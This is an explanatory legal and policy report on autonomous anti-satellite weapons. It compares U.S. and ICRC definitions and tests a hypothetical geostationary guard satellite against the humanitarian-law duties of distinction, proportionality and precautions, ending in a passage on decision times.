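# Autonomous weapons in outer space: dividing control between the operator and the device

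## What an autonomous weapon in orbit is and who decides what

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some equipment already works this way, such as the rapid-firing guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. The idea is newer in outer space. Satellites are worth attacking because they carry military communications, navigation signals and surveillance, and several states have built or tested the means to attack them. Some of these weapons may come to pick their own targets, because the radio link to a satellite can fail and an attack on it may arrive faster than people on the ground can respond.

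International humanitarian law, which limits how armed conflict is fought, places its duties on people. A person has to judge that an attack is lawful before making it. Anyone who wants to use or forbid an autonomous weapon in orbit therefore has to work out how much of the attack a person still decides and how reliably the weapon produces the result that person intended.

### Two definitions

The best-known definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its directive on autonomy in weapons. The definition covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator, where engaging a target means using the weapon against it. Such a weapon is still autonomous if an operator watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets,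 that an operator has selected. A specific group might be one particular flight of enemy aircraft. A weapon that attacks any aircraft of a given model is autonomous, because a model is not a specific group.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these categories to phrases used throughout the debate. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person is "in the loop", and the weapon does not attack until that person has chosen the target. With a supervised autonomous weapon, a person is "on the loop", watching and able to stop it. With an unsupervised autonomous weapon, the person is "out of the loop".

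The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of international humanitarian law. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, defines an autonomous weapon as one in which sensor readings trigger the force after a person has switched the weapon on. The weapon compares those readings with a target profile, a general pattern such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC concludes that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

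The two definitions agree on most equipment. Both include the ship's defensive gun and exclude a missile that homes in on an aircraft a pilot has picked. They differ on a few points that matter in orbit. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, while the U.S. Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive, along with unarmed platforms and all cyber capabilities. Software that broke into satellites on its own would therefore fall outside the American rules on autonomous weapons.

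The directive explicitly covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force (force without a physical blow), so a jammer can be an autonomous weapon under it. The ICRC defines engagement as applying force and gives mines, guns and munitions as examples. Whether a jamming signal counts as "force" under this definition is open to argument.

The Pentagon and the ICRC also differ on some homing missiles that find their target only after launch. The Pentagon treats these as semi-autonomous if operators use tactics that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on. On the ICRC's test the same missile looks closer to autonomous, because a match between a sensor reading and a profile triggers the final attack. An interceptor sent toward a region of orbit with its seeker running raises the same problem.

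Sources appear to disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist because they define them differently. The ICRC, which includes mines and defensive guns, describes them as a fact of present-day conflict. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development, but it was referring to weapons that independently identify a target and destroy it with no person controlling them.

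The American definition may soon change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. No updated text seems to have become public by early December. CSIS wants the new version to cover the software that assigns targets to weapons as well as the weapons themselves. That is sensible for satellites, because the computer that picks a target could be on the ground while the weapon it commands is in orbit.

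### The weapons and the orbits

A counterspace weapon disrupts, damages or destroys a space system. *From the Legal Vacuum to Autonomous ASAT (Anti-Satellite Weapons)* (Ricci Bitti, 2025) sorts the main types by how they reach the satellite and what they do to it.

Ground-launched missiles, called direct-ascent weapons, hit a satellite or explode near it. Russia destroyed its own satellite Cosmos 1408 this way in 2021, leaving a large cloud of debris. Co-orbital craft, which are already in space, manoeuvre close to the target and can ram it, grab it with a robotic arm, or fire a projectile or a chemical agent. They are hard to recognise as weapons because craft built to inspect or repair satellites have much of the same equipment.

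Lasers can dazzle or permanently blind a satellite's cameras, and high-powered microwaves can damage its electronics. Jammers overwhelm the radio link between satellite and ground with noise, and the effect generally ends when the jamming does. Spoofing feeds the receiver false signals. Cyber operations target the computers on the satellite or at the ground station, and in the extreme case let the attacker take control of the satellite.

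Ricci Bitti knows of no case in which a state has used an anti-satellite weapon against another state's object in orbit. This refers only to attacks on the satellite itself, as jamming of satellite navigation signals is routine in current wars.

Low Earth orbit reaches up to about 2,000 kilometres, and satellites there move at more than 7 kilometres per second and circle the planet in roughly an hour and a half to two hours. *Visionary Versus Reactionary* (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, 2025), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that a physical attack on a satellite in low orbit may leave only minutes to respond, so waiting for instructions from the ground could be disastrous. This is the main practical argument for autonomy in space.

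The argument that an operator has too little time to decide is weaker in geostationary orbit, a single ring about 35,800 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there takes one day to go round, so it stays above the same spot on Earth. Everything in the ring travels in the same direction at nearly the same speed, so neighbours approach one another slowly. A craft 10 kilometres below the ring drifts along it by about 94 kilometres a day and needs close to 13 hours to cover 50 kilometres. If it fires its engines and closes at 10 metres per second, the same distance takes 83 minutes, and at 100 metres per second it takes a little over eight. An operator therefore usually has time to think, unless an attacker has enough fuel to approach quickly.

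### What exists in late 2026

Steering is the one task satellites do on their own at scale today. *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (Ormsbee, 2025) describes how operators of large constellations increasingly rely on automated software to avoid collisions. In 2021 a Starlink satellite and a OneWeb satellite came dangerously close. Both companies' automated systems detected the danger, and the argument afterwards was about how such systems, and the people behind them, should coordinate. Automated steering does not make a satellite an autonomous weapon. The ICRC excludes autonomy in navigation alone, and the American directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. But the 2021 episode shows that automated craft with different owners already have to react to one another in orbit.

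States have tested parts of an orbital attack. Dinner (2026) reports in *1 private spacecraft intercepts another on Space Force's groundbreaking 'Victus Haze' mission* that the US Space Force completed its first tactical intercept of an orbital target in summer 2026. One privately built satellite intercepted another without physically attacking it. Dinner mentions a physical engagement as a possible next step.

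China seems to have gone further. Gândul's *China a testat în premieră o armă secretă în spațiu*, a Romanian account of Reuters reporting, describes a test in late October 2026 in which the Chinese satellite Shiyan-33 fired an interceptor at a missile launched from the ground. It is the first publicly known test of its kind. The evidence comes from three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters and from radar data showing small changes in the satellite's altitude around that time. Nobody has said publicly whether the interceptor hit the missile. Two of the sources said American officials fear China could use the same technology against US satellites.

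Neither test shows that a weapon in orbit has picked its own target. The target in the American mission was part of the exercise. The Chinese operators presumably knew which missile they were shooting at. If so, their interceptor would count as semi-autonomous under the American definition even if it steered itself over the last stretch. How much the satellite did by itself is unknown.

The largest plan is Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme that President Trump began, which is meant to include interceptors based in space, possibly thousands. This constellation does not yet exist (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). In April 2026 the Space Force announced prototype contracts with 12 companies. *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (Mullick, 2026) reported in August that the two firms had finished key ground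 tests.

By early December SpaceX was out of the interceptor contest. Interfax-Ukraine's *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів системи ПРО "Золотий купол"*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, attributes this to failure in the first stage of development, which included performance tests of basic software and engines. Anduril, Lockheed Martin and True Anomaly remain. SpaceX had belonged to the group writing the software to run a network of interceptor satellites, and any autonomy in choosing targets would probably be in that software. How much of the firing decision the software would take over does not appear to be public.

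Pentagon doctrine is moving toward permitting more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, quotes revised targeting principles under which artificial intelligence would start actions while people monitor them. The principles also raise the possibility that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the principles because the official was describing current systems.

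The weapon people fear most is a satellite that finds and attacks other satellites without human approval. Ricci Bitti calls the introduction of autonomous anti-satellite weapons "still experimental" and adds that military and industrial secrecy hides what they can do. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega wrote in mid-2025 that radiation in space was still too much for the powerful processors that sophisticated AI needs, and that so remote an environment offers few chances to train a system on realistic examples. Those obstacles matter less for a simple weapon. A jammer that switches on whenever something comes too close needs neither a powerful processor nor machine learning, but it would still select and engage targets by itself.

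### What the law already covers

Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the basic treaty of space law, forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or on other celestial bodies. It also forbids weapons tests and military manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Article IV does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, so a satellite that carries a jammer or a small interceptor does not break it. Autonomy does not change this, because Article IV does not expressly address weapons that use AI, as Bratu and Freeland (2026) note in *Winner takes all?*. Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing any weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014. Many NATO states have preferred voluntary confidence-building measures, and no such treaty exists.

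The legal vacuum in Ricci Bitti's title fairly describes arms control in orbit but fits the conduct of war less well. Article III requires states to carry on their activities in space in accordance with international law, including the United Nations Charter, which governs whether a state may use force at all. Once an armed conflict is under way, this law also includes international humanitarian law. The ICRC describes humanitarian law as technology neutral, so it doesn't need to mention AI or satellites to bind the people who use them.

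Three rules of international humanitarian law recur in arguments about autonomous weapons. Distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect incidental civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. The next section takes up the harder question of how these rules apply to a satellite that soldiers and civilians share.

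### The operator's choices and the device's parts

An operator and a device share control of an attack with an autonomous weapon. The operator is the person who activates the weapon and can make up to four choices: which target to attack, with which weapon, when and where. The commander, who gives the operator orders and sets the limits, may be someone else. The device has three parts. Its sensors observe what is nearby. Its targeting system compares the observations with a target profile and selects what to aim at. Its ammunition, which may be an interceptor, a laser beam or a jamming signal, produces the effect.

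No treaty divides control this way, but existing sources cover parts of the division. The Congressional Research Service explains that the human judgment American policy requires is involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" a weapon is used, rather than manual control. Those decisions are close to the operator's list. The ICRC's definition covers much of the machine's side, including sensors, a target profile and the application of force. Bratu and Freeland approach control through Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, under which a state keeps jurisdiction and control over the objects on its registry. They examine how well that concept applies as spacecraft become more autonomous. A state could plausibly keep control of a satellite in this legal sense while nobody in its armed forces chose a particular shot.

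An operator can define a strike narrowly or broadly. The target can be one named satellite or anything that behaves in a certain way, and the time can be this minute or any minute in the next three days. The ICRC is right that users of autonomous weapons cannot choose the exact target, time or place, but they can still set boundaries. According to the ICRC, commanders have to assess beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and period in which it is active. Wider boundaries therefore add to the strikes that someone must foresee and leave more of the outcome to the device.

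In orbit, each part of the device can undermine a sound decision. Sensors may lose sight of a craft that approaches with the Sun behind it. The targeting system may mistake a repair craft for an attacker. This is plausible because servicing vehicles have already docked with working communications satellites in geostationary orbit, and docking requires the kind of slow, close approach that a guarding device would flag as a threat. The ammunition may break the target into fragments that stay in the geostationary ring practically forever, or a jamming beam may also hit a neighbouring satellite. Even a device that works perfectly will attack the wrong satellite if the operator selects it.

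### The guard satellite

In a hypothetical armed conflict, a state stations a guard satellite beside one of its military communications satellites in geostationary orbit. The guard satellite can jam an approaching spacecraft or strike it with a small interceptor. The state considers three ways to divide decisions between the operator and the guard satellite.

| | Arrangement A: approval of each engagement | Arrangement B: limited advance authorisation | Arrangement C: open-ended autonomy |
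|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A person approves each one | The device engages anything that matches a set approach profile | The device picks |
| Weapon | A person approves it each time | A person has authorised jamming only | The device picks jamming or striking |
| Time | Within a 72-hour period | Within a 72-hour period | Any time in a year |
| Place | Within 50 km of the protected satellite | Within 50 km of the protected satellite | No set distance |

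The approach profile in B might combine a closing speed, a direction and a distance. It could match, for example, any object that comes steadily nearer on a path that would end at the communications satellite. Fifty kilometres is only about a fifteenth of one degree of the ring, but operators do keep several satellites together in spaces of that size, so the guard may have harmless neighbours inside its zone from the start.

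In A a person is in the loop, and the guard is a semi-autonomous weapon under the American definition. The ICRC would not class it as autonomous either, provided the interceptor does not select a target other than the craft the person approved.

C is autonomous under both definitions. The Pentagon would require two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve a weapon like it before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt, but only if an operator supervises them and can step in.

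B is hard to classify. A person has considerable control, having fixed the weapon, the period and the zone, but the device selects the target. An approach profile describes a kind of behaviour rather than particular craft, so it cannot be a specific target group. That makes B an autonomous weapon under the American directive. Because it does nothing but jam equipment, it would qualify for an exemption from the senior approval that C needs, though military lawyers would still have to review it. Under the ICRC's definition, whether B is an autonomous weapon depends on whether jamming is force. If the same profile could release the interceptor instead, B would be an autonomous weapon under both definitions and would lose the exemption.

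## Matching the legal duties to the operator and the device

Whichever arrangement the state chooses for its guard satellite, someone on its side has to comply with the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Each duty depends on both the operator's choices and parts of the device. Distinction depends on the operator's choice of target and the device's sensors. Proportionality depends on the choice of weapon, time and place, and on what the ammunition does after release. Precautions depend on someone verifying the target and being able to call the attack off.

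These duties may not apply at all, for two reasons. The main treaty on attacks refers to warfare on land, in the air and at sea, which may leave out orbit. Several of the duties also apply only to attacks, and jamming may not legally count as an "attack".

### Whether the treaty reaches orbit

Under Article 49(3) of Additional Protocol I, the treaty's rules on protecting civilians from attack apply to land, air or sea warfare that may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. An attack on a navigation or communications satellite can easily meet the requirement of effects on land, because people on the ground suffer when these satellites fail. An attack on a ground station is plainly land warfare, but one satellite firing on another is not land, air or sea warfare.

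The usual answer avoids Article 49(3) by relying on customary law, the general practice that states accept as legally required. Distinction, proportionality and precautions also bind states under customary law, and the customary rules contain no such clause. Berrang (2023), in *How would IHL apply to hostilities in outer space?*, relies on Article III of the Outer Space Treaty and on a 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which held that humanitarian law applies to all forms of warfare and to weapons of the past, present and future. Berrang advises the German defence ministry but wrote in a personal capacity.

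Some rules of war do not extend to outer space. Nasu (2022), in *Targeting a Satellite*, distinguishes rules made for one domain from rules that apply generally. Naval powers developed the law of blockade for the sea, so it does not justify interfering with a satellite that passes through a region of space. Humanitarian rules have a general purpose, so they also apply in space.

The *Woomera Manual* (2024), a non-binding restatement of the law on military space operations by an international group of experts, reaches the same result. Stephens, one of its editors, and Jarose, a rapporteur, report in *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations* (2024) that the editors found only one reference to outer space in the relevant treaties. They relied instead on the views of states, including a joint contribution from EU members, an Australian position paper and the American military's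 law of war manual.

The United States never ratified the Protocol and relies on custom instead, but this makes little difference. Kuplic and Sawmiller (2024), in *Humanity on the final frontier*, note that states outside the treaty generally accept its rules on military objectives and proportionality as custom. Both are US military lawyers who advise on space operations, and the article gives their personal views. For states that did ratify, it is unsettled how strict the duty to take precautions is in orbit. Article 57 requires "all feasible" precautions in choosing means of attack, but its paragraph on operations at sea or in the air requires "all reasonable" precautions, which sounds a little weaker. Neither phrase was written with orbit in mind. Since the law of attacks clearly applies there in some form, an adviser would be wise to work to the stricter "all feasible" standard.

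### When jamming is an attack

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. The guard satellite's protective job therefore does not exempt it. An interceptor strike is an attack, and so is burning out a camera with a laser. Jamming is harder to classify because the target usually works again once the jamming stops.

The ICRC holds that an operation is an attack if a party expects it to disable a space object, even if it causes no physical damage, directly or indirectly. It reasons that a state could otherwise shut down a satellite that critical civilian infrastructure relies on without applying essential rules protecting civilians. It acknowledges that others disagree. Kuplic and Sawmiller quote a narrower reading that five lawyers put to the International Criminal Court in 2020. Under that reading, an attack requires physical injury or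 damage, and electronic jamming does not qualify. The United States takes a similar position on cyber operations with temporary and reversible effects.

Kuplic and Sawmiller also give a hypothetical case that challenges the narrow reading. A hacker turns a geostationary communications satellite so that its antennas face the Sun, then overwrites its control software so that nobody can turn it back. The satellite is physically undamaged but will never relay another call. The two lawyers leave the case open, but it is hard to see why the satellite's owner or civilian users should care that the hardware survived.

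The *Woomera Manual* treats jamming as unlikely to be an attack. According to Stephens and Jarose, its editors found that in over 60 years no state had called the jamming of its satellites a use of force, let alone an armed attack. Early-warning satellites, which detect missile launches, are an exception in state practice. The manual also takes account of states that think a cyber operation may be an attack if it causes loss of function without physical damage. Hacking and jamming could therefore be classified differently even if they put the same satellite out of use.

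The lack of public accusations over sixty years is weaker evidence than it seems. Simonen (2026), in the *Journal of Autonomy and Security Studies*, points out that "attack" in the law of targeting differs from "armed attack" in the law of self-defence. A government that tolerates jamming in peacetime has mainly shown that it sees no ground for self-defence. Kuplic and Sawmiller add that states keep their military space operations very secret, so the lack of accusations does not prove that nothing hostile happened.

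Simonen's own test for whether an operation is an attack is based on its consequences. Most jamming disturbs a system only temporarily and does not qualify, but jamming that foreseeably makes an aircraft collide does, as does spoofing that runs a ship aground. The ICRC also counts indirect physical harm of this kind, so an operator who expects such harm can treat the operation as an attack without settling the wider dispute.

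The guard satellite may well meet Simonen's test. Suppose it jams the radio link that ground controllers use to steer an approaching craft. The craft's path ends at the communications satellite, so if the craft needs a command from the ground to brake, the jamming could cause the collision it was meant to prevent. Many craft would probably stop or back away by themselves after losing contact, but the operator may not know whether this one will. A state that adopts arrangement B on the assumption that jamming is not an attack is therefore taking a legal risk as well as a physical one.

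Some duties apply even to acts below the threshold of an attack. Simonen notes that Article 48 requires parties to direct their "operations", a wider word than attacks, only against military objectives. In the official commentary on the Protocol, the word covers operations that involve violence, so part of the dispute remains. Nasu considers that anyone who targets a satellite in an armed conflict must take constant care to spare civilians, whether or not the act is an attack. Parties also may not interfere with the work of hospitals. Hospital communications have no special signature and often no special frequency, as Simonen explains, so a jammer's sensors cannot recognise them.

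### Distinction and the shared satellite

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it meets two conditions. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Satellites that armed forces operate contribute to military action by their nature, as warships do. Kuplic and Sawmiller include the American GPS satellites in this group, although civilians worldwide use them. Simonen excludes military satellites operated by states outside the conflict. Commercial satellites from those states may have less protection. Stephens and Jarose report the manual's conclusion that a third party's civilian satellite can be a legitimate target once its military use makes it a military objective.

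A commercial satellite can become a military objective through its present use or its purpose, meaning its future use. American doctrine defines purpose as "intended or possible" future use, while the British and Australian manuals mention only intended use. The word "possible" would cover nearly every communications or imaging satellite, since the owner could sell capacity to an army. Kuplic and Sawmiller think most states would want specific intelligence of intended military use, such as a military contract, a modification to the satellite or a change in how it moves.

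A guard satellite's sensors could detect a change in a craft's movement and perhaps some new equipment, but not whether the enemy had hired it. This limits what the approach profile in arrangement B can achieve, because coming close to a military satellite does not make a craft a military objective. An enemy military craft on an inspection run is a military objective by its nature. A commercial repair craft becomes one if the enemy has hired it to disable the communications satellite, but remains a civilian object if it is on its way to refuel a neighbouring satellite. The approach could follow the same path at the same speed in all three cases.

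States could make it easier for the sensors to recognise the space systems that military operations should spare by identifying, registering and marking them, as the ICRC proposes in *Preliminary recommendations on possible normative development of responsible space behaviours*. A register would help only if the guard's targeting system could match the object in view to an entry. It would also not show whether the owner of an unlisted craft had leased it to the enemy.

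Military and civilian users often share satellites, sometimes in complicated ways. Intelsat-22, which Nasu uses as an example, carries transponders for the Australian Defence Force and 72 others that serve network providers, media companies and governments across four regions. In a war involving Australia, an enemy would have to decide whether the target was the whole satellite or only the Australian equipment.

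Kuplic and Sawmiller think most lawyers would call the military equipment a military objective by nature, and the whole satellite a military objective by use because the equipment depends on the satellite's power and steering. Beaulieu (2023) raises the same issue in *State Practice and Military Objectives*. David Koplow, an American law professor, argues that mixing military and civilian functions on one satellite breaches the duty to protect civilians from attacks. Beaulieu objects that this argument depends on counting one satellite as several objects.

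For shared satellites, the ICRC and Berrang say the attacker should, where feasible, choose a weapon that affects only the part with a military use, such as a single transponder. An interceptor cannot do that, but a jammer might if the operator knows which frequencies the military customer uses and the equipment is precise enough to avoid disrupting the others.

### Proportionality and the people who lose a service

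The civilian harm an attacker must weigh is death, injury and damage to civilian objects. The rule does not list the loss of a telephone line or a weather forecast, and lawyers disagree about whether such losses count.

The ICRC counts all foreseeable harm, direct or indirect, in space or on Earth, including the effect of impairing civilian use of the targeted satellite itself. Berrang gives the example of a shared navigation satellite whose destruction could lead to plane crashes, road accidents and disturbances in financial markets. The military gain from destroying it might be small if the enemy has a backup.

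Kuplic and Sawmiller explain that under the narrower American reading, commanders need to weigh only immediate or direct harm that they can foresee, not mere inconveniences or temporary disruptions. If a power station fails and patients in a connected hospital die soon afterwards, those deaths count, but jobs lost at a bombed tank factory do not. Some states, including the United States, Denmark and Israel, also see no legal duty to count damage to the civilian part of a shared object once the whole object is a military objective. American commanders often consider lost services, but as a matter of policy rather than legal duty.

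Under both readings, therefore, the crashes that a loss of satellite navigation could foreseeably cause count. The readings differ on services whose loss hurts people slowly or through several steps. Kuplic and Sawmiller work through such a case. An enemy air force controls armed drones through some of the frequencies on one transponder of a commercial satellite, and the attacker plans to jam the whole transponder. A chain of companies resells the remaining frequencies to government agencies, aid organisations, and oil and gas firms. About 60 per cent of the area the transponder serves is international waters or neutral territory. The signals are encrypted, and the last company in the chain refuses to name its customers.

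They answer that an adviser would probably leave out the companies' lost business and the unnamed aid organisations' problems as too remote. Damage to oil equipment would matter only if the attacker expected it as a direct and foreseeable result. The result is less clear on the ICRC's view. The attacker does not know who the users are, but it knows from the company's advertising that they include aid organisations and public agencies. It can foresee that some will lose their connection, even if it cannot foresee the consequences.

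A debris fragment that hits a civilian satellite causes physical damage to a civilian object, which counts in the proportionality judgement on any reading, but such hits are hard to predict. The American software for estimating collateral damage does not cover targets in orbit, and a good estimate needs facts about the target's mass and structure that the enemy probably keeps secret. Debris can also last so long that an attack today may damage a satellite that nobody has built yet.

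Kuplic and Sawmiller say that the commander should decide in good faith on the information reasonably available. The standard comes from the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway in the Second World War. The judges found in hindsight that the destruction had not been militarily necessary, but they assessed the situation as it had appeared to Rendulic at the time. The two lawyers add that the information should ideally include a model of how the debris would spread and of present and planned traffic in the orbit, which keeps commanders from using the standard to excuse a failure to investigate.

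The ICRC goes further and seriously doubts that anyone who launches a destructive physical strike in orbit could limit its effects as the law requires. That doubt seems well founded for the guard's interceptor, which would scatter fragments among the satellites the ring exists to serve. Many of these satellites would belong to countries outside the war, and Simonen stresses that the protection of civilians extends to those countries' civilians.

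Space law may give those countries further protection. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with due regard to one another's interests in space. Kuplic and Sawmiller believe a state may suspend this duty where it is incompatible with self-defence. Nasu holds that belligerents still owe due regard to third states. The difference could matter to the guard's neighbours, but an attacker who has honestly counted the damage to them when assessing proportionality has already done much of what due regard would require.

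### Precautions before and during an attack

Article 57 is the most practical of the rules. It binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify the target, choose means that spare civilians and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

Verification draws on both the operator's intelligence and the device's sensors. Intelligence officers may know who owns a satellite and who has hired it, while the sensors show where it is and how it is moving. Neither source is enough on its own to verify a shared satellite, and in B the two are never combined for a particular craft, because the operator approves the profile before any craft appears.

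The choice of means lies mostly with the operator. Berrang suggests that attackers may first have to try the methods that create the least debris, such as a cyber operation before a physical strike. Stephens and Jarose report many ways to neutralise a satellite without hitting it. Frequency hopping, a common defence in which a military user switches rapidly between frequencies or satellites, makes the gentler methods less useful. Kuplic and Sawmiller warn that this may push commanders away from temporary jamming and toward destruction. But it also weakens the case for destruction, because an enemy that can move its signal elsewhere almost without interruption loses little when one satellite is destroyed. Kuplic and Sawmiller expect commanders to consider targeting ground stations and user terminals instead.

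Whether an attack can be cancelled depends heavily on the means of attack. An operator can stop a jamming signal at any moment if the link to the guard works, but an interceptor in flight may have no abort function. The duty to cancel arises when a problem "becomes apparent", and nothing becomes apparent to a person if nobody is watching the guard's data. On a literal reading, a commander could therefore escape the duty by arranging not to know. That seems inconsistent with the duty of constant care, so the more sensible reading is that planners must keep some feasible way of learning that an attack has gone wrong.

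### Judgements that expire

An operator who activates an autonomous weapon makes legal judgements early and relies on them later. Some of these judgements stay valid for a long time. If an enemy military satellite was a military objective on Monday, it almost certainly still is on Thursday, and the same is true of a warship. But the satellite may break down permanently in the meantime, and destroying it would then normally bring no definite military advantage.

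An object's use can change much faster than its nature. A company may lease satellite capacity to an army one week and to a broadcaster the next. According to the ICRC, a company's satellites keep their protection "unless and for such time as" they are military objectives, so a satellite that has become one may be a civilian object again when the lease ends. With frequency hopping, the change can take moments. Kuplic and Sawmiller point out that a frequency may stop being a military objective as soon as the military user moves to another. An authorisation given even an hour ahead cannot account for changes that fast.

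Proportionality judgements also go out of date, at a speed that depends on the weapon. The operator can rule out using the interceptor in the geostationary ring with a single decision, because the fragments will be just as harmful next month. An estimate of who will lose service from jamming is good only until the customers change. Nearby satellites can also change the judgement, because a zone that held two other satellites at activation may hold three when the device engages.

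The operator needs to know how long each fact behind an authorisation will stay true and who would find out if it changed. Advance authorisation works well for a named military satellite but badly for a commercial satellite on a short lease, unless someone keeps checking the lease and can contact the device.

### The decision inside the software

A target profile turns part of a legal judgement into numbers. Somebody decided that an object approaching at a certain speed, on a path that ends at the protected satellite, is a target. Arguably, that person made the decision that the law regulates. If engineers set the speed two years before the war and planners loaded the profile a month ago, the operator who switches the guard on decides little except when to do so. The duties of an attacker would then have shifted, at least in part, to developers and planners.

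The reply is that an attack begins only when a person activates a weapon that will act on the number in its program. By activating it, that person adopts the profile as the rule for this attack. Similarly, an officer who orders strikes from a list that others prepared still makes the decision to strike. The best support for this reply comes from proportionality. An engineer working in peacetime cannot make that assessment without knowing who the enemy is, who will be using the satellites nearby, or what military advantage an engagement will bring.

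The reply is more convincing about developers than about planners. Article 57 binds people who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so an officer who sets the profile for a particular operation has duties alongside the operator. The law covers developers' work mainly through Article 36, which requires states to review new weapons.

The argument about software does expose a weakness in the idea that the operator adopts the profile, because someone who does not know what the numbers mean cannot meaningfully adopt them. If the guard's profile ignores the difference between a craft that is braking and one that is speeding up, the operator has to know this to judge whether the weapon can tell a docking from an attack. Kuplic and Sawmiller's standard of reasonably available information counts against an operator who lacks this knowledge. The enemy may hide the purpose of its satellites,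 but the profile belongs to the operator's own side and can be explained before activation.

### The guard satellite under each arrangement

The table applies the duties to the three arrangements and treats jamming as an attack.

| | Arrangement A: approval of each engagement | Arrangement B: limited advance authorisation | Arrangement C: open-ended autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction: the operator | Judges one craft, with current intelligence | Judges a type of approach, up to 72 hours ahead | Judges no particular craft or approach, up to a year ahead |
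| Distinction: the device | Must keep track of the approved craft | Must also recognise the profile, which cannot reveal who is using the craft | Must pick out military objectives by itself |
| Proportionality | Operator weighs the known target, weapon and neighbours | Operator has excluded the interceptor, but must allow for every craft that could match | Device may release the interceptor with no person weighing the fragments |
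| Verifying the target | Operator and sensors check the same craft | Operator checks the profile and sensors check the match | Only the sensors check |
| Cancelling | Operator can refuse; stopping later depends on the weapon | Operator can stop the jamming if someone is watching and the link works | Same conditions, for a whole year, and the interceptor may be past recall |
| Judgements that may expire | Those that change between approval and effect | Leases, neighbours and civilian users during 72 hours | Nearly all, including whether the war is still going on |

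Arrangement A can still produce an unlawful attack. The operator may have poor intelligence about a commercial craft, or approve the interceptor without asking where the fragments will go. But it does put the facts that can go out of date in front of a person at the time of use.

In B the operator has dealt well with debris, by allowing only jamming, and fairly well with time. The remaining problem is the target. If the period were cut from 72 hours to 24, fewer craft might match the profile, but a match would still not indicate whether the craft was a military objective. B would be much easier to defend if the operator knew that no civilian craft had any reason to approach during the period.

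For C to be lawful, the state would need good grounds to expect that anything the guard engaged over a whole year would be a military objective and that neither weapon would cause excessive civilian harm. It might have such grounds in a remote orbit that only the two enemies use. In the geostationary ring, where repair craft are at work and other operators' satellites are close by, it is very hard to see how anyone could honestly make that judgement at the start of the year.

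## Choosing between approval, supervision and advance authorisation

An operator can approve an engagement only if the warning, the decision and the command all fit into the time before the threat arrives. If they don't fit, someone has to decide earlier or leave more of the decision to the device. The first step in choosing between arrangements A, B and C is therefore to compare the time needed with the time available.

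Approval, supervision and advance authorisation differ most clearly in what happens when the operator does nothing. Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, offers both approval and supervision (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot (approval, or "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (supervision, or "on the loop"). With advance authorisation, the device engages whatever meets conditions set beforehand, whether or not anyone is watching.

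### How much time there is

It takes about 0.24 seconds to send a picture from a guard satellite in geostationary orbit to the ground and a command back. The round trip to the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. These delays make it hard to steer an interceptor by hand, since one moving at 1 kilometre per second travels 240 metres in 0.24 seconds, but they hardly affect a decision about whether to fire.

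The speed of the approaching object matters far more. An object covers 50 kilometres in 83 minutes at 10 metres per second, but in 5 seconds at 10 kilometres per second. Closing speeds that high occur in low orbit, where satellites' paths can cross at steep angles. Closing speeds are lower in the geostationary ring but can still be high. Rockets often deliver satellites there along a transfer orbit, a long ellipse that touches the ring at its highest point. A craft at that point moves about 1.5 kilometres per second slower than the satellites in the ring, so it and a satellite could close a gap of 50 kilometres in 33 seconds.

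The operator does not get all of this time. Suppose that the guard's sensors need 20 seconds to establish where an object is heading, and that jamming must begin before the object comes within 5 kilometres. Then:

time to decide = (detection distance − 5 km) ÷ closing speed − 20 seconds − signal delay

| Closing speed | Time to cover 50 km | Time to decide if detected at 50 km | Time to decide if detected at 500 km |
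|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 83 minutes | 75 minutes | nearly 14 hours |
| 100 m/s | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 7 minutes 10 seconds | 82 minutes |
| 1.5 km/s | 33 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 minutes 10 seconds |
| 10 km/s | 5 seconds | none | 29 seconds |

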